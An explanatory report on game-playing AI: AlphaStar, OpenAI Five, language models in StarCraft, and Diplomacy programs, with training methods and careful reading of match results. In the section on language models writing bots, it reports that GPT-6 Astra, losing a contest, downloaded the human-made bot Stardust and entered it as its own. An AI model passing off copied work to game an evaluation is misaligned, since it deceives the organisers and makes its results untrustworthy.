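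Lee (2021) reports in *AI still has long way to go* that Song afterwards called the bots' playing styles "structured and stereotyped". Kim Kyung-joong, who led MJ Bot's development, told Lee that the bot followed scripts and couldn't make decisions in real time. It had also lost most of its practice games against 20 human players. Song had won his world title ten years earlier, so he wasn't the hardest opponent the organisers could have found. Choi (2020), one of AlphaStar's developers, concludes in the thesis *AlphaStar* that no earlier StarCraft program could compete with even strong casual players.

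### What held them back

The fog of war hides most of what an opponent is building. A poker program can consider every hand the opponent might hold, because a hold'em opponent starts with one of only 1,225 possible pairs of cards. In StarCraft, the opponent could have any combination of buildings and units in any hidden part of the map. A player can send a unit to scout, but has to decide when to send it and what to conclude from a brief look.

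Scripted bots also had difficulty adapting to that information. Their programmers had to anticipate each situation and write a response to it, and a human opponent could look for a situation they had missed. The game doesn't pause while a player thinks, so a program had little time to search for a better plan.

The number of possible actions also made learning difficult. In a simplified example from Liu, a player using a mouse takes three steps to have a worker construct a building: moving the camera, selecting the worker and placing the building. If each step involves one of five commands and one of 65,536 points on the map, there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ possible sequences. A program that can refer to each unit directly needs only one step, and with four commands, 64 units and the same 65,536 points, it has about 17 million options. A program given ready-made "macro actions", such as "build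 a pylon", might have only three options. In the full game, DeepMind counted about 10²⁶ possible actions at each moment, even though AlphaStar could refer to units directly.

A program that learns by trial and error must also work out which of its thousands of actions caused a win or a loss. Choi's example is an attack with Banshees, flying Terran units that can turn invisible. The player has to scout the enemy's defences, construct a series of buildings, produce the Banshees, research invisibility and attack at the right time. If any step is missing, the player would have done better not to try. If a program acting at random had a 10% chance of getting each of the five steps right, it would complete the attack once in 100,000 games. In nearly all the others, a partial attempt would waste resources, so the program would learn to avoid Banshees.

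DeepMind and Blizzard, the company that makes StarCraft, released tools for research on StarCraft II in August 2017. DeepMind's first learning program couldn't beat even the easiest opponent built into the game, according to Liu. A year later, *TStarBots* (2018) reported wins over the hardest built-in opponents, which cheat, and over some human players in the Platinum and Diamond leagues, the fourth and fifth from the bottom of the game's seven leagues. But TStarBots relied on macro actions designed by people, who had therefore solved part of the problem for it.

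### How AlphaStar learned from human games

AlphaStar is a neural network that receives a list of visible units and their properties, a simplified map and figures such as the player's resources. It also has a memory of what it has seen and done earlier in the game. To cope with the huge number of possible actions, it chooses each action in parts. It picks a type of action, such as an attack, then the units to carry it out and their target. Similarly, someone typing a five-letter word chooses among 26 letters five times, rather than choosing once among almost 12 million combinations.

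The network first learned to predict what people did in nearly a million recorded games. For each game, it also received a short summary of the player's strategy, including the order of the first buildings and the types of units. This let it learn many different plans instead of a blend of them. The resulting version, AlphaStar Supervised, played better than 84% of active players, although it had never practised against an opponent.

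The next stage was reinforcement learning, which worked roughly as follows:

1. Choose a recorded human game with the same race and map, and give the network a summary of that player's strategy.
2. Play a game against another program.
3. Make actions more likely if they led to better results than the network expected, and less likely if they led to worse ones.
4. Apply a penalty if the network's buildings and units differ from those in the human game.
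5. Apply another penalty if its probabilities for each action move too far from those of AlphaStar Supervised.

AlphaStar had already trained on games in which people completed all five steps of the Banshee attack, so it could start with a working attack and improve it. Without the penalties, it might have dropped the attack after a few losses and never learned to do it well. In its matches against people, AlphaStar had no assigned opening to follow.

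Liu objects that these methods also discouraged AlphaStar from finding new tactics and make its success less relevant to problems without a large collection of human examples. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman play without any human games, but DeepMind thought AlphaStar would have had almost no chance of finding good strategies that way. Still, AlphaStar didn't simply copy people. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player, told DeepMind that its strategies and style were "entirely its own".

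### Why plain self-play goes in circles

Self-play can fail in StarCraft because, as in rock-paper-scissors, no single strategy beats all the others. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program starts by always playing rock, and each new version trains only against the one before it.

| Version | Plays | Against the previous version | Against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | | |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | Wins |
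| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Draws |

Version 3 can no longer beat version 1, and version 4 is identical to version 1. The program still appears to improve steadily because each version beats the one before it.

One solution, called fictitious self-play, is to train against a mixture of all earlier versions. Version 3 would then still have to play against rock. DeepMind found that even this wasn't enough for StarCraft, because some strategies are harder to learn than others. Suppose a program plays scissors so clumsily at first that it usually loses even to paper. It will stop practising scissors before it gets good at it, and never learn that always playing paper is a mistake.

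### The league

DeepMind responded by training a league of programs, called agents, with different goals. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes three types of agent. The table combines that description with agent counts quoted in an online discussion in which gwern took part.

| Type | Number | Trains against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one for each race | Itself and the whole league | Beat everyone |
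| Main exploiter | 3, one for each race | Main agents | Find flaws in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6, two for each race | The whole league | Find flaws shared by the whole league |

Training regularly saved copies of the agents and kept them in the league as opponents. It reset the exploiters to AlphaStar Supervised from time to time, so that they would look for new weaknesses instead of refining the same attack. The league produced almost 900 distinct players over 44 days.

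Suppose the main agent plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A main exploiter soon learns to play only paper, which wins half its rounds against the main agent and loses only a quarter. Any opponent who noticed this could play scissors, but the exploiter only has to beat the main agent. The main agent now faces paper often enough that it has to play less rock. When the exploiter starts again, it has to find a different flaw.

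The main agents seem to have largely avoided cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Choi reports around 3 million cycles among Protoss agents that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents, counting only trios in which each agent won at least 70% of the time against the one it beat. Part of the difference arises because the league contained more exploiters. But if every Protoss agent had saved equally many copies, there would have been only about 60 times as many possible trios with an exploiter as without one, while the actual ratio of cycles was about 15,000 to one.

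### The matches against TLO and MaNa

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar against professionals in December 2018, using an earlier version trained in a simpler league. This version could play only as Protoss, against Protoss, on one map. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 a week later.

TLO played Zerg professionally, not Protoss, so his match was the weaker test. MaNa specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced these results, described him as one of the ten strongest Protoss players. But five games are too few to measure a program's advantage precisely. A program that won 55% of its games against MaNa in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of winning five in a row.

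The professionals also had little chance to learn from one game to the next, because DeepMind picked a different agent from the league for each game. A weakness that MaNa found in one agent might not exist in the next. This version could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, which helped start a dispute about whether the match was fair.

DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. MaNa beat it in a live exhibition game on 24 January 2019. The program had built a large army, mostly of Stalkers, a basic Protoss unit. MaNa scouted carefully and won with Immortals, which are strong against Stalkers, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019).

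DeepMind pointed out that this prototype had trained for only seven days. But DeepMind had also used its internal leaderboard, not games on the public ladder, to estimate the prototype's matchmaking rating (MMR) at over 7,000, a level only the best professionals reached. One loss doesn't prove the estimate was too high, but it is a reason to prefer ratings from games against people.

### The anonymous ladder games

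Such ratings became available in summer 2019, when AlphaStar played on StarCraft II's European ladder. It could now play all three races against any opponent, with a camera and a stricter limit on its speed. Players could choose whether to be matched with it, but Blizzard didn't tell them which games were against AlphaStar. The results counted towards their ratings as usual.

DeepMind tested three versions of AlphaStar. AlphaStar Supervised played 90 games, and AlphaStar Mid played 180 after 27 days of training in the league. AlphaStar Final then played 90 after 44 days of training, starting from the ratings that AlphaStar Mid had reached, according to The Register (2019). The table compares the three versions with the best professionals. The ratings come from the discussion with gwern, where a commenter quoted AlphaStar's figures from the published paper and gave approximate figures for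 the professionals. The results by race come from *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019).

| Player | MMR | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Supervised, average | 3,699 | |
| AlphaStar Mid | about 5,500–5,700 | |
| AlphaStar Final, Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |
| AlphaStar Final, Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| AlphaStar Final, Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Top professionals | over 7,000 | |
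| Joona "Serral" Sotala, 2018 world champion | over 7,300 | |

All three of AlphaStar Final's ratings were high enough for Grandmaster, the top league. On average, they placed it in the top 0.15% of the region's roughly 90,000 players, or about the top 135. With 30 games per race, luck could have noticeably changed each rating. For example, a player exactly as good as their opponents would win at least 18 of 30 games about 18% of the time.

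AlphaStar's rating seems to be comparable to a human player's. Choi reports that its results against stronger and weaker opponents closely followed the rating system's predictions, as did those of human players rated above 6,000. AlphaStar Final was rated about 1,000 points below Serral as Protoss and almost 1,500 below him as Zerg. Its average rating had risen by roughly 350 to 550 points between the Mid and Final versions, less than half of what it still needed to catch up with him.

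The ladder test may also have overstated AlphaStar's strength, because opponents who didn't know they were facing a program couldn't prepare for it. But after 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had all played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and DeepMind started switching accounts. MaNa said that, as a professional, he could still see some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

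Researchers disagreed about what the result meant. Jon Dodge of Oregon State University told Scientific American that he hadn't expected AI "to essentially be superhuman in this domain so quickly". David Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland called AlphaStar the strongest program for any StarCraft game, but said that it wasn't close to world-champion level and was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. Irpan (2019) admitted in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* that he had been clearly wrong to expect it to beat everyone in anonymous games. The ratings support Churchill's view, since they put AlphaStar Final level with many professionals but not reliably above the best ones.

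### The games against Serral

AlphaStar played Serral, though not in a formal match. Visitors to Blizzard's BlizzCon convention in Anaheim on 1 and 2 November 2019 could challenge it on computers in the arcade, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019). Serral lost four of his five games.

AlphaStar won all three of its games as Protoss and its only game as Zerg, but lost as Terran. At least two of its wins were close. It controlled its units extremely well and built up its economy very efficiently. In the game it lost, it prepared for an early Zerg attack and kept building the same units after Serral had switched to stronger ones. It also left gaps between its buildings that Zerg units could run through.

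This was AlphaStar's best result against any individual player, but it is weak evidence that the program was better than Serral. If the two had been equally good, AlphaStar would still have had about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. Serral was also playing on an unfamiliar computer without a warm-up, and AlphaStar played most of the games as its best race. A streamer at the same event won seven of ten games against AlphaStar.

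The version at BlizzCon may have been stronger than the one on the ladder. Choi describes the games as an additional evaluation run after the main research, and DeepMind hadn't published the results when he wrote his thesis in 2020. A longer match against Serral, with time to prepare and his own equipment, could have settled the question, but DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete and moved on.

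### Later learning programs

Other researchers tried to reproduce AlphaStar's methods. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source program that also combined imitation learning with a league. Its developers didn't have Blizzard's permission to use the ladder, so they couldn't give it an official rating and instead invited Master and Grandmaster players to play against it. It lost one game to a Grandmaster. These tests suggest that the league method also worked outside DeepMind, but they don't show that TStarBot-X was stronger than AlphaStar.

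As of October 2026, no program seems to have achieved a better public result than AlphaStar against top StarCraft II professionals. Much of the recent work is instead about how well language models can play a game they weren't specifically built for.

### Language models as players

Most of these studies use StarCraft II's built-in opponents, which have ten difficulty levels. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists level 7 as Elite, and levels 8 to 10 all cheat. In 2019, DeepMind described the Elite opponent as about as good as a human player in Gold, the third-lowest of seven leagues. The first imitation-only version of AlphaStar beat it in 95% of games. A language model that beats level 7 is therefore still far from AlphaStar's strength in 2019.

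Early attempts struggled well below that. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games against level 5. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) reports that a small model won 73% of its games against level 7 after training on StarCraft data. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) paired language models with a model that predicts how the game will develop. This raised the win rate of the larger of the two language models tested by 30 percentage points at levels 5 and 7 and by 15 at level 6.

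Speed is a particular problem for language models, because a long chain of reasoning can take many seconds. Some tests avoid this problem, including *Orak* (2025), a collection of video-game tests that paused StarCraft II while the model generated its response. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each won all four games against a built-in opponent under these conditions, but a person would also play much better if the game stopped before every decision.

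*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the game running and divided the work between two models. JEV, the faster model, usually chose the next action in under half a second, while GPT-6 Astra set longer-term goals about once a minute. Ordinary game code decided where to place buildings and carried out detailed orders.

JEV alone couldn't beat even level 2 within 20 minutes. It chose only among actions it could already afford, so it kept spending its minerals and never saved enough for a second base. With GPT-6 planning, the system could save by temporarily removing less important purchases from JEV's list. It then won all four of its games against levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7.

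Four games are too few to estimate a win rate, and Ma and colleagues had also improved other parts of the system, so the difference may not be entirely due to the planning. The combined system lost its only game against level 8, in which it never launched an attack. It was also poor at controlling small battles, winning 7 of 105 fights in tests of that skill alone, compared with 3 for JEV.

### Language models as programmers

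Language models can also write a bot to play for them. In *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), each model gets an hour to write a Protoss bot for Brood War in C++. During that hour, it can run practice games against other bots, read reports on those games and revise its code. The finished bot plays without help from the language model, so the model's slow reasoning doesn't matter during the game.

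In the updated *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but its bots won only 7% of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, three of the strongest bots written by people. The conditions were also easier than in a real tournament, with only three maps and Protoss opponents. Liu wrote in 2021 that no Brood War bot could beat professional players. Unless the best bots have improved greatly since then, the ones that language models write in an hour are far below professional level.

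More time may help models write stronger bots. Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026), a Polish news report, describes a separate contest in which GPT-6 Astra was doing badly, downloaded Stardust and entered it as its own bot. McPheeters removed the copied code and let the model continue with its original program. A few hours later, he reported that this program could beat top-tier opponents. The report doesn't give the number of games, so it isn't clear how often the program won.

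## How did OpenAI Five go from one-against-one games to beating the Dota 2 champions?

In August 2017, a program from OpenAI beat leading professionals in one-against-one games of Dota 2. Its successor for the five-a-side game, OpenAI Five, lost to two professional teams in August 2018 and beat the world champions, OG, less than eight months later. Between those matches, OpenAI kept the same learning method and continued training the same network, even as the game and the network itself changed.

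### One against one

Some tournaments include one-against-one games. OpenAI's program learned these through self-play, but its developers chose the sets of items it could buy and trained it separately on one opening manoeuvre.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how quickly the program improved. On 8 May, a tester with a matchmaking rating of 1,500, higher than about 15% of players, said he was improving faster than the program. It beat him in early June. By the end of the month it was winning most games against a tester rated 3,000, above 58% of players. On 8 July it narrowly won its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500, above 99.99% of players.

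On 7 August the program played three current or former professionals and lost only one game. It then beat Artour "Arteezy" Babaev 10–0 and Syed Sumail "SumaiL" Hassan, whom OpenAI called the top one-against-one player, 6–0. On 11 August it beat the former world champion Danil "Dendi" Ishutin 2–0 on stage at The International. Morris (2017) reported that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, called this the first defeat of the world's best players in competitive esports.

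The program still had weaknesses. In the game it lost on 7 August, a professional known as Pajkatt bought a healing item unusually early, which the program had never trained against. OpenAI added the item to its training. SumaiL called the newest version "unbeatable" but won two of three games against the previous day's version. Visitors to the tournament then played more than 1,000 games against the program and found several ways to win. One was to lure its creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers on each side, into chasing the player around the map until the program lost its tower.

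### From amateur teams to two defeats

The table shows OpenAI Five's main matches. The percentiles come from the company's June announcement of the five-a-side program (OpenAI, 2018) and its later report on the August match. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the results against professional teams.

| Date | Opponents | Games won–lost by OpenAI Five |
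|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | OpenAI employees (46th percentile) | 1–1 |
| 6 June 2018 | Employees, then audience members (90th–99th percentile) | 4–0 |
| June 2018 | Amateur team (93rd percentile) | 2–1 in the first three games |
| June 2018 | Semi-professional team (99th percentile) | 2–1 in the first three games |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals (99.95th percentile) | 2–1 |
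| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, professionals | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, professionals | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium, professionals | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports, professionals | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance, professionals | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, world champions | 2–0 |

The match on 5 August showed how much the result depends on the choice of heroes. According to OpenAI (2018), once both sides had chosen for the first game, the program estimated its chance of winning at 95%, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even. It won in under 22 minutes. In the second game it estimated its chance at 76% and won again. For the third, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the program, which estimated its chance at 2.9% and lost.

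Four days later, Team Secret beat it in private. At The International, it lost to paiN Gaming and then to a team of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes paiN as one of the top 18 teams in the world and says the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

The rule for couriers, the units that deliver items from the shop, had also changed. In earlier matches each hero had its own invulnerable courier, so the program's heroes could keep receiving healing items and never stop attacking. At The International each team had a single courier that could die, and the program had trained with it for only six days. Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) cautioned that such changes made the August matches hard to compare. OpenAI didn't think the courier had caused the defeats. The program's loss to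 Team Secret under the old courier rule supports this.

The lengths of the games suggest a different problem, a weakness in long games. All three of the program's wins that August took 25 minutes or less, and all five of its losses took more than 35. Berner and colleagues say that early versions tended to join large group fights rather than gather resources, and couldn't recover if they fell behind. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players*, gold, which buys upgrades, matters more than the number of kills, and both human teams seemed to notice the difference. In October, OpenAI Five won two games against Team Lithium that each lasted more than 48 minutes.

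### What the network saw and did

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Each time, it received about 16,000 values from the game instead of an image of the screen. These included the positions and health of visible units, the time until certain events, and which abilities were ready to use.

The network had about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them belonged to a memory component called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carried information from one decision to the next. This helped when the fog of war hid an enemy hero. The input then showed only where the hero had last been seen and how long ago, so the network had to use information carried by the LSTM to estimate where the hero might have gone.

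Five copies of the network played together, one for each hero. They had identical parameters and nearly identical inputs, but each had its own memory and an input identifying its hero. Like AlphaStar, each copy picked a type of action first and then a target. Each had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions on average, depending on its hero. Hand-written rules handled some other decisions, including which items to buy.

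### Learning from rewards

OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. A policy is the network's rule for choosing actions, and "proximal" means that each update keeps the new policy close to the old one. The method repeats these steps:

1. Play part of a game with the current policy, recording each action and how likely the network was to choose it.
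2. As in AlphaStar's training, make an action more likely if the rewards that followed were higher than the network had estimated, and less likely if they were lower.
3. Stop adjusting an action's probability in that direction once it has changed by about 20% of its original value.

Suppose a wounded hero has a 10% chance of attacking. If it attacks and the result is better than the network estimated, PPO raises the chance of attacking in that situation, but gives no credit for going above 12%. If the attack goes badly, PPO lowers the chance, but gives no credit for going below 8%. These limits keep a few lucky fights from changing the network's whole style of play.

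As in StarCraft, a win or a loss alone shows little about which actions mattered. OpenAI therefore used shaped rewards, which also give points for intermediate results that players generally consider good. The program got 5 points for a win and 3 for every 500 gold, and lost 1 for each death. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on. For example, destroying a barracks was worth 6 points at the start but only about 0.8 after 40 minutes. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so the two teams couldn't both score well by leaving each other alone.

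A setting called team spirit determined how much the heroes shared their rewards. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn none. With team spirit at 0, that hero keeps all 10. At 0.3, it gets 7.6 and each teammate gets 0.6. At 1, all five get 2. OpenAI started with a low setting so each hero could learn which of its own actions worked, then raised it to 1 so the heroes would play for the team.

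As training progressed, OpenAI also extended the network's time horizon from one minute to 14, which gave later rewards more weight. A reward five minutes away went from less than 1% of its full weight to about 70%.

The shaped rewards weren't a perfect substitute for winning. While fixing an error, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because it hardly affected the shaped reward. In a smaller experiment, a network rewarded only for the game's result still learned to beat OpenAI's hand-written program consistently, but learning took much longer.

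### Practising against old versions

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, a program that only practises against its latest version can forget how to beat earlier strategies. The system gradually stopped choosing older versions that the current one beat easily, so most of the older opponents it faced were still useful practice.

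This was simpler than AlphaStar's league. OpenAI Five had no exploiters and didn't begin by imitating human games. OpenAI instead varied the training games by randomising the heroes, their starting strength and the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that gives a large reward when killed. Early versions always lost to Roshan and would otherwise have learned to avoid it, but its health was sometimes close to zero, so they could discover that killing it was worthwhile.

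Thousands of processors played these games in parallel. At first, each game had to finish before the network could learn from it. By then the network had changed so much that the data was often useless or even harmful. In the final system, the processors sent data after roughly every 34 seconds of play.

### Surgery

OpenAI Five's training took ten months, and Dota 2's publisher, Valve, kept releasing new versions of the game, including one eight days before the match against OG. Developers normally retrain a network from scratch after a major change to its inputs or its task. To avoid this, OpenAI developed methods, which it called surgery, for changing a trained network without losing its skill.

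Suppose part of the network calculates a danger score as 2 × nearby enemies − 3 × the hero's health. To include the number of seconds until new monsters appear, the developers add 0 × seconds to the formula. The score stays the same, so the network plays exactly as before. Training can then change the zero if the new information is useful.

Three days after the second defeat at The International, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory, which increased the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. The developers started the new parameters at small random values, as large as they could make them without noticeably weakening the program. If they had used zeros, the new memory units would all have behaved identically, and training could never have made them different.

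OpenAI had to give the network control of new actions gradually. In Dota 2, for example, a player can pay gold for a "buyback", which brings a dead hero back immediately. Hand-written rules originally determined when to use one. When OpenAI let the network take over all at once, it used buybacks badly, and then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides wasted them. The developers reversed the change and let the network control buybacks in a small share of the training games, then gradually increased that share. If the program got worse, they went back and tried again more slowly.

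Berner and colleagues count more than twenty surgeries in ten months. Their list of successful changes has only 15 dates, but some dates cover several changes. OpenAI later trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game, and it beat OpenAI Five more than 98% of the time, so the repeated changes had probably held OpenAI Five back.

### Reading the TrueSkill curve

OpenAI tracked progress with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. It rated the program through games against 83 reference opponents, mostly the program's own earlier versions. A program that acts at random scores 0. OpenAI's hand-written program, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. That gap of about 149 points is roughly 18 times the lead that means winning 80% of games.

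OpenAI Five won games against amateur and semi-professional teams in June 2018 and a match against former professionals in early August. It still lost to current professional teams later that month, but on 5 October, six weeks after The International, it won all three of its games against Team Lithium. It beat OG the following April. The professional teams varied in strength, so six weeks is only a rough estimate of how long the program took to overtake them.

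Berner and colleagues warn that the curve is biased against earlier versions. They tested every version on the final edition of Dota 2, although the earlier ones had trained with different maps, items and rules. If a November version and a January version were equally good at the games they trained on, the November version would still lose more often at the January game, because parts of it would be unfamiliar. Some of the improvement on the curve would then come from the change of game. Berner and colleagues suspect that this bias contributed to one visible bend in the curve, close to the time when the network took control of buybacks and Valve released a major update.

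OpenAI (2019) reports that the version that played OG won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost at The International. This figure has the same problem, because those games also used the newer edition of Dota 2, as OpenAI acknowledged. Results against people don't have this bias, because human professionals play the current game too. The switch from losses to wins against professionals is therefore better evidence of real improvement than the exact shape of the curve.

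### What the match against OG showed

OpenAI Five beat OG in San Francisco in games lasting 38 and 21 minutes, its first public victory over a current professional team. The 17 available heroes allowed about 4.9 million pairs of line-ups, and the program had estimated its chance of winning with each. It put that chance at 53% before OG's first pick in the opening game and 65% afterwards. Some of its advantage therefore came from choosing heroes from a restricted pool, which OG didn't normally play with.

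WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose an unorthodox line-up to exploit what they thought were the program's weaknesses. OG killed several of its heroes about five minutes into the first game, but lost three of their own in a row around the 18-minute mark and never recovered.

Two games are too few to estimate reliably how often OpenAI Five would beat OG. If the teams had been equally strong, the program would have won 2–0 a quarter of the time. Even a program that won only 22% of its games against OG would have a 5% chance of winning 2–0.

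The earlier matches strengthen the case. OpenAI Five won its last 12 listed games against professional teams, a streak that an evenly matched team would manage only about once in 4,000 attempts. But ten of those games were private, and the rules and the program changed between matches. The games are good evidence that OpenAI Five was better than the professional teams it met, under the rules they played, but weaker evidence that it was better than the very best teams.

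OG may also not have been at their best. Dot Esports noted that they had taken a long break after winning The International and were ranked 27th on the professional circuit. But they won The International again that August, so the ranking probably understated their ability.

A short series is an especially limited test in a team game. Professional teams study their opponents' previous matches, practise responses together and try new combinations of heroes. OG had little chance to do this against a program that played differently from human teams. It is also unclear from the score how much of the advantage came from teamwork, fast control of individual heroes or the choice of line-up. Berner and colleagues say the win didn't prove the program could handle every kind of challenge, which is why OpenAI opened it to the public the following week.

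Berner and colleagues call OpenAI Five's performance "superhuman". It was very probably better than most professional teams at the restricted version of Dota 2 it played, but it didn't play the best teams for long enough to show that it would keep beating them.

### Later systems

OpenAI retired the program from competition in April 2019. As of October 2026, no later system seems to have played a fuller version of Dota 2 at this level. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) and *Learning to Play* (2026) both still use OpenAI Five as their example of superhuman play in Dota 2. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) set out to remove the limit on heroes in Honor of Kings, another game of the same type. OpenAI had also tried to add more heroes, but the program didn't reach professional level with them in time for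 the match against OG.

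## How well do programs play Diplomacy, with and without negotiation?

A Diplomacy program has to cooperate with people who are also trying to beat it, whereas OpenAI Five's heroes could rely on one another because copies of the same network controlled them all. In 2022, Meta's Diplodocus finished first in a tournament without messages, and its Cicero came second among the regular players of an online league with free negotiation. Both were clearly better than the average participant, but neither played well enough over enough games to show that it could reliably beat the best human players.

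### Playing without messages

A player wins Diplomacy outright by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. If nobody does, most studies of these programs give each player a share of the points in proportion to the square of their number of centres. Suppose six players survive with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 centres. The squares add up to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42%, and the player with 5 centres scores 25/238, or 11%. With seven players in the game, the average score is always 14.3%.

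In no-press games, players can communicate only through their orders, for example by supporting another player's unit to suggest an alliance. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found that when people played such games, about 15% of their support orders went to another player's unit. Only 8% of those orders determined whether the supported unit succeeded, compared with 24% in games where players could talk privately.

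For decades, Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules. DumbBot gave each province a value and ranked its possible orders accordingly. Albert, the strongest of these programs, estimated each order's chance of success and formed alliances even without messages. Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network, DipNet, to imitate people, using a collection of more than 150,000 games. They tested it only against other programs. In 208 games against six copies of Albert, it won 29%, about twice the share expected of a player as good as Albert.

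Further training through self-play made DipNet worse at cooperating. The retrained version supported other players' units slightly more often, but the share of this support that made a difference fell from 10% to 5%.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe SearchBot, a Facebook program that combined imitation with search. On each turn, it went through these steps:

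1. List the sets of orders that a network trained on human games rates as most likely for each player, usually up to five sets for every unit the player has.
2. Estimate the final scores for combinations of these orders by playing on for two or three turns as the network predicts people would.
3. Use regret matching, the rule from the rock-paper-scissors example, to find an approximate equilibrium for the current turn.
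4. Play SearchBot's part of that equilibrium.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy and averaged a score of 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. It ranked 17th of 901 players of no-press Diplomacy, the version without negotiation.

Gray and colleagues also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses in the programs. Each played alone against six copies of the same program. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet and 5.7% against SearchBot, in 35 games against each program. Gray and colleagues concluded that expert humans could not exploit SearchBot.

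That conclusion is too strong. The convention applies to the game with messages, and six identical programs may cooperate with one another more smoothly than with a person. Gray and colleagues also trained a program to exploit a faster, weaker imitation of SearchBot, and that program scored at least 42%. SearchBot itself was probably harder to exploit, but checking would have taken too much computation. The anonymous games are better evidence of SearchBot's strength, and they indicate that it is an expert player.

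### Why self-play failed among people

SearchBot still relied on human games. Its successor DORA, the program that was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy, started with random networks and learned entirely through self-play.

DORA did badly in the seven-player game. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament in which DORA and three other programs played against 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. DORA's average score was 13%, which ranked it 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games.

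Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which program had played. One wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what people would do. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia wouldn't attack. Another said it attacked too many players at once and didn't allow for them turning against it.

With only two players, DORA could rely on equilibrium play without knowing how people behave. But cooperation requires partners to expect the same things of each other, and many sets of expectations can work equally well. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. Programs that learned to talk only by talking to one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long they trained. Similarly, in no-press Diplomacy, a support order that one copy of DORA treats as an offer of alliance might mean nothing to a person.

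DORA-like programs had trouble playing with people and also with separately trained programs of the same kind. Two such programs, trained equally well, could each look very weak in a game where all the other players were copies of the other program.

Starting with human games wasn't enough to fix the problem. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) used a form of self-play designed to limit drift from human habits. The resulting program was stronger than programs that only imitated people but weaker than those that searched. Bakhtin and colleagues tried DORA's method on networks that had first learned from people. This version averaged 15% against a mixed group of programs, compared with 13% for DORA, and it predicted human moves less accurately as training went on.

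### piKL

The solution was to penalise a program for departing from human-like play throughout training, and again when it chose its moves. The method, called piKL, assumes that each player *i* wants to maximise

*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

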